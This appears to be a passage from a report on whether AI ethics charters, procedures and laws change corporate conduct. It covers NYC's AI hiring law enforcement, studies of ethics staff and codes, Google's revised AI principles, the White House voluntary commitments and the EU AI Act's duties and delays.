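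In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered the law's first two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

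In this case, a second body examined the enforcer, the DCWP, which most accountability arrangements do not provide for. The DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could reduce null compliance, because an inspector could watch how recruiters use a score instead of relying on the employer's description.

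The department became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. But in April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) listed cases about matters such as delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, and none brought under Local Law 144. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

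The extra staff should make it easier to catch defective audits, since the Comptroller's reviewers found many in public documents. It is harder to catch an employer that has wrongly decided the law doesn't apply to it, because the department has to find out how much the employer's recruiters rely on the score.

### The human at the end of the chain

Many charters call for a human to make or review important decisions. Putting one identifiable person in charge does not necessarily solve the problem of many hands, because someone can be formally in charge without being able to correct the system.

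Suppose the hiring company asks a recruiter to confirm every rejection. The tool rejects 840 of 1,000 applicants, and she has one eight-hour day to review the rejections, which gives her 34 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She sees the score but not the reasons for it. She can approve a rejection with one click but must write a justification to overrule the tool. She will probably approve nearly all the rejections.

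If a rejected applicant later proves discrimination, the company can point out that a human made the final decision. The recruiter then takes the blame for a model she didn't choose and a workload she didn't set, which protects the company and its suppliers. Writers on automation call someone in her position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

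The recruiter's signature could also help the company avoid an audit under Local Law 144, because the company could claim that the score is only one factor in her judgement. If she approves whatever the tool recommends, the company is relying on the score alone and needs an audit, but nobody outside the company can see how often she disagrees with the tool.

Human review can correct a model's mistakes when the reviewer has information the model lacked and the authority to act on it. A loan officer who can look up the woman's account will notice that she has paid off her debt, and can correct the score in a minute. The recruiter has neither the information nor the authority, and adding her name to the decision doesn't give her either.

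A company can test whether its reviewers provide real oversight. It could take 20 applications that experienced recruiters agree deserve an interview, mix them in with the day's rejections, and count how many a reviewer picks out. If she finds only two, the company should give her more time and information, or stop citing her review as a safeguard. The manager who set her workload should have to explain the result.

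## Do charters change what developers and companies do?

Suppose the hiring company adopts a charter, and a year later it delays a launch because its ranking tool shortlists too few women. The delay may be due to the charter, or to a lawyer's warning, a newspaper story or an engineer who would have objected anyway. To isolate the charter's effect, researchers would have to compare people or companies that have a charter with similar ones that don't.

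Researchers have rarely run controlled experiments to test whether charters change what developers and companies do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included a controlled experiment. Most of what we know about charters therefore comes from what practitioners tell researchers and what companies choose to publish.

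### An experiment with software developers

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an earlier experiment that compared people with and without a code of ethics. The code came from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and covers all computing work, not only AI.

The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 short cases, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online. In each case they chose between two actions or answered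 that they were unsure. For example, a developer with a deadline could copy data onto a personal hard drive and work at home, or stay late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases, either for students or for professionals.

In some cases the code could hardly have made a difference. Nearly all the students chose to stay late at the office, 27 of 29 with the code and 32 of 34 without it. Opinion was more divided in other cases, such as one about intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without it. In groups of about 50 people, chance alone will produce a gap that large in at least one of 11 cases roughly a quarter of the time, so the researchers were right not to count it. But with groups this small, the study could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed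 one decision in ten. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results.

The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only the added effect of reading the code itself. Participants read the code once, alone, and reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a real manager waiting for an answer. The experiment didn't test a code that a company teaches its staff, discusses in meetings or enforces. It also didn't test whether adopting a charter changes how a company spends its money or what products it builds.

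Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect.

One case in the study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, while the other students were more willing to. The researchers suggest that examples from the news might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. They may be right, but students who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

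### Ethics staff at technology companies

Many companies that published AI principles also hired people to apply them. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to these people. The researchers, three from Stanford University and one from Google, interviewed 25 people. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, but four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics.

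Ethics staff mostly found their colleagues agreeable, but they lacked authority. Product managers controlled the time and budget, and their goal was to launch products. Teams often asked for ethical advice only after training a model, when any major change would delay the launch. One participant said nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her they had no time and had to get the product out.

Companies also rewarded people for meeting numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company was expected to show that the company would lose more money without a safeguard than with it, but he never saw evidence that concrete. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness also wanted a target, and asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%. Like the two managers at the hiring company, they needed a number that the principle of fairness doesn't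 provide.

Without authority, ethics staff had to persuade people. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another found out which members of a team had the most influence and made sure they attended when he presented his results. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships this work depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

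Persuasion sometimes worked, but unevenly. Ethics staff worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so a team that ignored the risks of its product could end up with the least scrutiny. Objecting was also personally risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches and had no protection if he did. Participants said people from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face this kind of pressure.

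The sample can't show how common these problems are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been more frustrated than most, or freer to talk. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six people are too few for an estimate, but a team is unlikely to have influenced product managers who didn't know it existed.

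The interviews suggest that public commitments had some effect. One participant said there must have been some support from the leadership or "the team wouldn't have formed". But the companies mostly didn't let the team delay a product.

### What later studies found

Companies seem to take AI ethics more seriously than before. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. In studies from 2023 onwards, Deng and colleagues found greater awareness, more specialised jobs and more regular testing. Differences in whom the researchers interviewed could explain part of this trend. But for one of the studies, researchers interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and these practitioners also thought that AI ethics had become more important.

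More than 120 of the 161 studies nevertheless mention that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's failings.

Recent interviews have mostly revealed the same obstacles. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes engineers in technology, finance and other industries who could name safeguards they wanted but couldn't put them into practice. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Raising concerns could harm an engineer's career, and companies rewarded speed more than careful work. If these engineers are typical, teaching developers about a charter won't help much, because they already know what it would tell them.

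Money was the most frequent problem in Switzerland, according to *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews with 11 professionals and academics and a workshop with 13 participants. Companies often had no budget for responsible AI or underestimated how long it would take. They could also lose profits if a check stopped a project, and one interviewee admitted that a manager who badly wanted a project to succeed might look for ways around the checks.

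Some developers don't think the principles concern them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on work with a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible-AI processes. It found that practitioners felt disconnected from the tools and resisted using them, and that this was a more urgent problem than how to refine the tools. This part of the study included only five formal interviews, though the researchers also sat in on meetings. Senior managers may not notice such resistance. CheckPoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports on interviews by the Institute of Business Ethics and the training company Acteon, which found that organisations can fail to see the gap between their own principles and behaviour.

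Companies have also changed whom they hire for "responsible tech" jobs. Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that jobs focused on ethical technology, such as AI ethicist or algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance came to dominate. These shares don't show how much the number of ethics jobs fell, and some compliance staff may do work that ethicists used to do. But someone hired to meet legal requirements has less reason to raise a concern that no law covers.

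MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives, describes two more encouraging cases. A Nordic energy company began using performance reviews to consider whether data scientists had taken part in fairness audits or raised ethical trade-offs. A European telecommunications firm created an award for teams that made difficult ethical decisions, such as shelving a promising model because it might be unfair. Both companies changed what they rewarded, a change that the ethics staff in the Stanford study had lacked. ai@cam (2026), a Cambridge University initiative, similarly concludes that principles can shape behaviour in local councils if the council connects them to forms, purchasing rules and defined roles.

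In such cases it is hard to tell how much the charter contributed. The telecommunications firm might have created its award without one. An adviser quoted in the same article says, "Companies define principles based on what they're already doing." If so, a company's conduct can match its charter even if the charter changed nothing.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's AI principles of 2018 were more specific than most. Employees had protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for drone surveillance. Google did not renew the contract, and published principles with a section called "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. According to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, the pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft.

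On 4 February 2025 Google removed that section. In the new text, Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*). Google's executives explained that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018 (quoted in Bicheno, 2025, *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*) and said that democracies should lead in AI development (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

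The old promise was easier to check. If Google had designed AI for a weapon, anyone who found out could have said it had broken the promise. To show that Google has broken the new promise, a critic would have to know how much oversight the company applied and then argue that it wasn't "appropriate". When Google dropped the prohibition, it also described its procedures in more detail, in a report on how it evaluates risks using measures that match NIST's framework.

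It is hard to tell whether the pledge restrained Google while it lasted. The employees protested before the contract ended and before Google made the pledge, so the protest may have caused both. The pledge's removal is some evidence, though weak, that it mattered, because a company has little reason to accept bad publicity for deleting a promise that does not restrict it. But Google may also have wanted to show governments that it was open to military work, whether or not the pledge had ever stopped a project.

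The pledge did give critics something to quote. The privacy organisation EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). In his *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions*, US Senator Markey cited the 2018 principles and complained about the "vague language" of the company's announcement. Amazon and Microsoft couldn't face the same accusation because they hadn't made the promise. Holding companies to their charters therefore has an awkward side effect, since a company can avoid such criticism by promising less.

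### Scoring companies on their White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report on their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had made public by the end of 2024.

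The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, which means it met 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The results for individual indicators are more informative than the average:

| What a company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports inappropriate uses of its model | 15 |
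| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It tests for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on indicators they had other reasons to meet. Any company that sells a model wants customers to know what it can do, and all 16 met the indicator on forums by belonging to the same government-backed consortium. Only two companies showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, which were what the ethics staff in the Stanford study most often lacked.

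A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight was about public reporting and a company could have kept the others without disclosing it. This caveat matters most for the security of model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average score was 17%, but a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Five companies did disclose something about theirs, though, so complete silence wasn't necessary.

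A high score doesn't prove much either. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking audio and images as AI-generated, but several of them don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The commitments were so vaguely worded that the two researchers who scored the companies initially disagreed on about a quarter of the results.

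Above all, the scores don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies signed or for companies that never signed. Part of their search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, at least six months before anyone signed, so a company could have earned points for something it was already doing. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the commitments partly described what those companies did anyway.

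### How OpenAI talks about ethics

Researchers can also study whether companies still use the language of the charters. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical". The table gives the yearly counts for three groups of words.

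| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| Safe, safety | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |

OpenAI's academic publications mentioned ethics more often than its website articles did, in 31 of 180 cases, but mostly in passing. One website article used the word only because a newly appointed executive had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber.

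Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into safety and increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics. They consider this ethics washing, which means publishing ethical commitments without changing conduct. Their counts show that talk of safety and risk grew enormously, though some of the growth must come from OpenAI publishing more, since the counts are totals and not shares of all words. The counts give little support to the claim that OpenAI is dropping the vocabulary of ethics. The word "ethics" was never common on the website, doesn't appear in the counts before 2019, and peaked in 2024.

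Word counts are also a poor guide to conduct. The word "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because it is a technical term in machine learning for how a system chooses its actions. The ethics worker who avoided the word "fairness" was trying to make products fairer. OpenAI, which rarely writes about ethics, had the highest score on the White House commitments. The words a company prefers may still affect whom it hires and which problems it considers its own, as Wilfley and colleagues argue, but they would need evidence from inside OpenAI to show it.

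### Influence on other texts, and on people

Charters have clearly influenced other documents, including the European guidelines and, through them, the EU's AI Act, as the later texts name the earlier ones. But the Act might have been similar without the charters. Europe already had laws on data protection and discrimination, and its legislators could have drawn many of the same requirements from these.

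Charters have also given people from different professions some shared vocabulary. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use the seven requirements from the European guidelines to train engineers, policymakers and members of research ethics committees. Participants identify a concern in a realistic case, decide which requirement it falls under, and then choose a measure to address it. In early trials, deciding on the requirement was harder than it looked. For example, a concern about software that profiles employees' behaviour could fall under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency. A shared list helps people explain why something worries them, but they still have to work out which measure to take.

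Outside such training, the vocabulary may be less widely shared than it seems. Guy, Cox and colleagues studied 80 responsible-AI policies and documents from more than 60 organisations in eight sectors. According to the summary in *Project outputs*, they found that the policies were highly fragmented and differed on what matters in practice.

The best evidence that principles reach developers comes from the interviews that Deng and colleagues reviewed. In the United States and the United Kingdom, practitioners often first learned about responsible AI through company-wide policies and public debate, and some said they realised its importance when their employer introduced its own policy. In Australia, the government's AI ethics principles had a similar effect. Practitioners in continental Europe more often mentioned the EU's data protection law.

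This influence is real, though people aren't always good at identifying what changed their minds. It is also an influence on awareness, but both the Manchester and the Stanford interviews describe people who were fully aware of a problem and couldn't do anything about it.

### Why there is so little causal evidence

No study described here shows that a charter made an AI system fairer, safer or easier to understand. Hardly anyone has looked in a way that could detect such an effect, so this isn't evidence that charters never have one. The effect is hard to isolate because companies choose whether to adopt a charter, and those that care most about ethics are probably the most likely to do so. They often adopt one while also hiring ethics staff, answering critics and preparing for new laws. Researchers usually need a company's permission to observe any of this, and a company has little to gain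 from a study that may find its charter useless.

Better studies are possible. A company with 50 business units could introduce its charter in 25 of them, chosen at random, and in the other 25 a year later. If the first group tested 60% of its new systems for bias during that year and the second group tested 40%, the charter would be a likely reason for the difference. Head office would have to keep everything else the same for both groups, including budgets and training, or the researchers would be measuring the combined effect of the charter and the other changes.

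Governments can't easily choose at random which companies sign a commitment, but researchers could score companies before and after signing, and score others that never sign over the same period. Suppose the signatories' average rises from 40% to 53%, while that of similar non-signatories rises from 30% to 42%. Most of the signatories' improvement would then have happened anyway, and the commitments could account for about one percentage point of it.

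Both studies would still measure what companies do and publish. To find out whether a charter changed the ranking tool, someone would also have to compare the shortlists, because a unit could test every system it builds and still shortlist women half as often as men.

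## Do procedures and binding rules do better than charters?

One clear advantage of procedures and laws over charters is that an outsider can check whether a team ran a test or filed a report. It is less clear whether procedures and laws make AI systems fairer or safer, and few creators of ethics tools have tested whether the tools change what developers build. The European Union's AI Act has gone furthest in turning a charter into law, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

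### The tools available in 2019

Morley and colleagues checked more than 1,000 search results for anything that could help a developer build an ethical system, and kept 425 sources. They sorted the tools into a grid of AI4People's five principles by seven stages of development.

The tools were spread very unevenly across the grid. Developers had the most tools for explaining a model's outputs during testing. Nearly all the tools for beneficence were for the planning stages, and there was very little for deployment, when a system goes live. Morley and colleagues suspected that so many people had worked on explanation because it looks like a problem mathematics can solve. The team behind the ranking tool could have found plenty of software to estimate how much each part of an application contributed to its score, but hardly anything on how recruiters behave once they see a score.

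Most of the tools were also hard to use. They came with little practical guidance, and even those with free code often had thin documentation and required a lot of skill. Some could help a company hide what it was doing. If a mortgage lender rejected a woman because of her sex, a tool for counterfactual explanations could list many innocent-sounding changes that would have got her approved, such as a much higher income or a smaller loan, and the lender would never have to mention the real reason.

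The survey could not include companies' unpublished tools, and its search ended in July 2019. Many more have appeared since then, so a shortage of tools is no longer the main problem.

### Fairness checklists

Checklists are among the simplest procedures and are well known for their use by pilots and surgeons. But misused checklists contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s, according to Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. Pilots skipped items they considered redundant, or ran several together, and missed something critical.

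Researchers wanted a fairness checklist that developers would use, so they designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, in 14 interviews and 27 workshops. Without a checklist, fairness work at these companies depended on luck and a few determined people. One data scientist said an engineer would occasionally notice something that looked unfair, and colleagues would find a fix. Another practitioner complained that "there's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something", so anyone who raised a concern became an "annoying squeaky wheel".

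A checklist could provide the missing checkpoint. If "assess fairness criteria" is an official step, asking about it is part of someone's job rather than an obstacle to the launch. Practitioners also said that when time ran short, teams first dropped whatever wasn't part of the official process.

But they worried that teams would complete the items superficially, or would learn to satisfy any numerical target "without making things more fair". The researchers therefore left out thresholds and wrote instructions for teams to define their own fairness criteria and ask the people affected about them. A checklist without a number is harder to game, but it would not help the hiring company's two managers.

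The practitioners expected the most trouble with consulting outsiders and with monitoring fairness after launch. Their teams typically monitored a live product's revenue, speed and number of users, but not its fairness, even if they had tested for fairness before launch. Morley and colleagues had also found few tools for the stage after launch.

The project produced a checklist but no evidence about its effects, since nobody compared products built with and without it. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own work. It starts from the problem that general-purpose resources can be too general to use. Customising them helps, but it also lets a team remove the items it would find most awkward.

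### Do the tools work?

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, covered a wider range of tools and found 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 of them. Most of these evaluations tested whether people could use the tool, typically by observing a few users in a laboratory. Very few tested whether the tool changed how anyone developed AI.

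A tool can be easy to use and still achieve nothing. Datasheets are meant partly to stop people from misusing datasets. To test whether they do, researchers would have to find out whether misuse fell after a company adopted datasheets, and whether the datasheets caused the drop. Asking ten data scientists whether they found the form clear doesn't show either.

The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse assesses the quality of studies of teaching methods, so a school can see how good the evidence is before it buys a new curriculum. Berman and colleagues would like something similar for AI tools. They note that they could examine only published evaluations, and companies may have done others internally. The lack of published evidence therefore doesn't prove that the tools fail, but a company choosing between them has little evidence to guide it.

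Some tools include measures that earlier research had found problematic for judging AI systems. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed tools that governments and international organisations publish or promote, and found that more than 38% mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three such measures. VentureBeat puts the sample at 18 tools, so that is about seven. The percentage doesn't separate tools that only mention a bad measure from those that build it in, which do more damage. At least 12 entries in the OECD's much larger catalogue of tools had the same fault.

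Kaye and Dixon call some of these uses "off-label," a term from medicine, because a measure that suits one purpose can mislead when used for another. For example, US regulators use the four-fifths rule for hiring, but skin-cancer software that flagged 12% of one group and 8% of another would fail it even if the disease was simply more common in the first group.

A government's name on a tool may make such mistakes more likely, since users assume somebody has already checked it. Kaye and Dixon found that some publishers assessed the quality of their tools and others did not. VentureBeat adds that companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the testing tools, and that these companies also build many of the systems that need testing.

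A sound tool can still leave the hardest decision to its user. The World Privacy Forum, which published Kaye and Dixon's report, later described how Chile's government uses a template for buying AI. Officials wondered how to weigh a supplier's price against criteria such as discriminatory effects. The template requires them to consider both, but they still have to decide how much more to pay for a fairer system.

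### Why a certified company can build a harmful product

Certification under a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 involves a visit from an outside auditor, who can refuse the certificate. This makes it look like a stronger guarantee, but the auditor checks how the company works, not how good its products are.

Suppose the hiring company has a certificate. It assesses risks, trains its staff and compares men's and women's shortlisting rates every three months, and its tool always stays within the five-point limit. But nobody compares the rates by age. In one year, the tool shortlists 360 of 2,000 applicants under 50 (18%) and 30 of 500 older ones (6%). The company has followed its own procedures, so the auditor may have no reason to withdraw the certificate. A good auditor might ask why the impact assessment overlooked age, but the standard doesn't list groups that every company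 must test.

Defenders of certification can reply that the same procedures let the company find the problem. When a rejected 58-year-old complains, the company can look up every application, its score and the version of the model that produced it. It discovers that the tool shortlisted 24 of 150 older applicants from January to April (16%), but only 6 of 350 after an update in May (under 2%). It now knows what went wrong, when, and which 350 people to contact. A company with a charter but no records could not check his complaint.

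This is the best argument for procedures, and it holds even if they don't prevent harm, as long as someone examines the records. The company in the example investigated because a man suspected he had been denied an interview because of his age and complained. If every older applicant assumes that a better candidate got the interview, nobody will examine the records. Anyone who wants to examine them also needs access, which a voluntary standard doesn't give to applicants or equality bodies.

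### What the AI Act kept of the seven requirements

A law can create that access. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Smuha contrasts the EU's binding AI Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most other regulators had issued.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others alone. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which are either part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or stand-alone systems for certain sensitive purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists software for sorting CVs and for credit scoring as high-risk, so both the hiring company and the bank would have to comply. Most duties fall on the "provider", who develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. Others fall on the "deployer", who uses it, and the hiring company is both provider and deployer.

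The European expert group's 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements. The table shows what became of them in the AI Act as amended in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each change in the Act's text.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main articles on high-risk systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | A duty for providers and deployers |
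| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | A duty |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Data governance is a duty; privacy stays mostly with data protection law |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13, 86 | A duty, owed mainly to deployers and authorities |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16, 27 | Much narrower |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Voluntary |
| Accountability | 17, 43, 72, 73, 99 | A duty, with fines |

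Human oversight gained the most from becoming law. The provider has to build the system so that people can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer that gives a recruiter 34 seconds per rejection and discourages her from overruling the tool would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

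Transparency became a duty too, but mostly between businesses. The provider must give the deployer instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. The woman the bank refused has a more limited right to ask the bank to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision seriously affects her.

Accountability now means that providers must have a quality management system, monitor their products after launch and report serious incidents. Most breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market, access that a voluntary standard does not give them.

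The Act also does better than New York City's hiring law at dealing with companies that decide the rules don't apply to them. A provider that thinks a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must write down why and register the system in an EU database. Outsiders can then at least see that the provider claimed an exemption, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information it must register.

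The Act still relies heavily on companies to judge their own compliance. Among the stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside body to assess them before launch. The hiring company would check its own tool against the law and declare that it complies.

### How fairness became a matter of data

The expert group's fairness requirement covered unfair bias, accessibility and the participation of the people affected. The AI Act made accessibility a duty, left participation to voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95, and addressed bias in Article 10, on data governance. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.

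This duty is narrow because it covers data, and unfair results can also come from the choice of what to predict, the cut-off score and the way recruiters use the ranking. The retrained tool, which shortlists women at 72% of the men's rate, doesn't automatically breach Article 10, because the article sets no limit on differences in results. Applicants could still sue under Europe's older discrimination laws, which apply whether or not a machine made the choice.

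Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank would have to make this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

The law has become more helpful on one problem that the charters left open. To test for bias against disabled applicants, the hiring company needs to know who is disabled, but data protection law restricts the use of health data. The new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would be inadequate. The company must protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

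Those conditions settle part of the conflict between fairness and privacy, which no charter did, but applicants can still decline to answer. The rule against sharing the data might also make it harder to have an outside body collect the answers, which would otherwise be one of the better solutions.

The Act does least for environmental and social well-being. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models' energy use, but makers of high-risk systems can choose whether to commit to limiting environmental damage. The company could ignore its tool's effects on the climate or on recruiters' jobs and still comply fully with the Act's chapter on high-risk systems.

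Binding duties can also weaken later. Until July 2026, companies had a vague duty to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning that staff understood the AI they used. Under the amended article, they must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level, so a short training video could be enough.

### Harmonised standards, and who writes them

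The Act repeatedly uses words like "appropriate" without defining them. The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The Commission asks a standards organisation to write detailed technical rules and, if it approves them, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. Companies may comply in another way, but must then prove that their method is good enough.

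For AI, the job went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations with members from each European country. Critics object that their committees will end up deciding questions of value, such as what counts as an "appropriate" measure against bias in hiring. If a standard allows women's shortlisting rate to be 80% of men's, an unelected committee has decided how much inequality applicants must accept. If the standard lets each company choose its own margin, the company decides, and the law presumes that it decided correctly.

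Part of the worry is about who takes part, because committee work takes years and a large software company can spare an expert more easily than a charity for disabled people can. According to *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, one exception is the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to the first standard from the beginning. But only the national members of CEN-CENELEC can vote.

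Defenders of the system answer that a parliament can't write test protocols for every kind of software and would take years to update them. The Commission also checks each standard before citing it, and can issue its own specifications if the standards bodies fail. This is a good defence for measures of accuracy or security, but it is less convincing for fairness, where the two managers disagreed because they wanted different things, not because they lacked expertise.

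So far the objection is mostly theoretical, because only one standard, EN 18286, exists. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. It applies to every sector and is a management-system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard. A company that follows it can therefore presume that its management system satisfies the law, but the standards that would help it judge bias or human oversight are still unfinished.

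### Why the EU postponed its main duties

The missing standards are also one reason the high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extension to August 2025. In October 2025 they agreed to publish some drafts directly after a positive first vote, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, and aimed to deliver by the end of 2026.

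On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the law. The European Parliament agreed to an amended text on 16 June 2026, and the member states' governments did so on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

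| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |
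| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Legislators gave two main reasons. The standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Without them, companies would have had to spend more on compliance than expected, and might have interpreted the rules differently from one country to the next. Legislators also said the changes would not reduce the level of protection.

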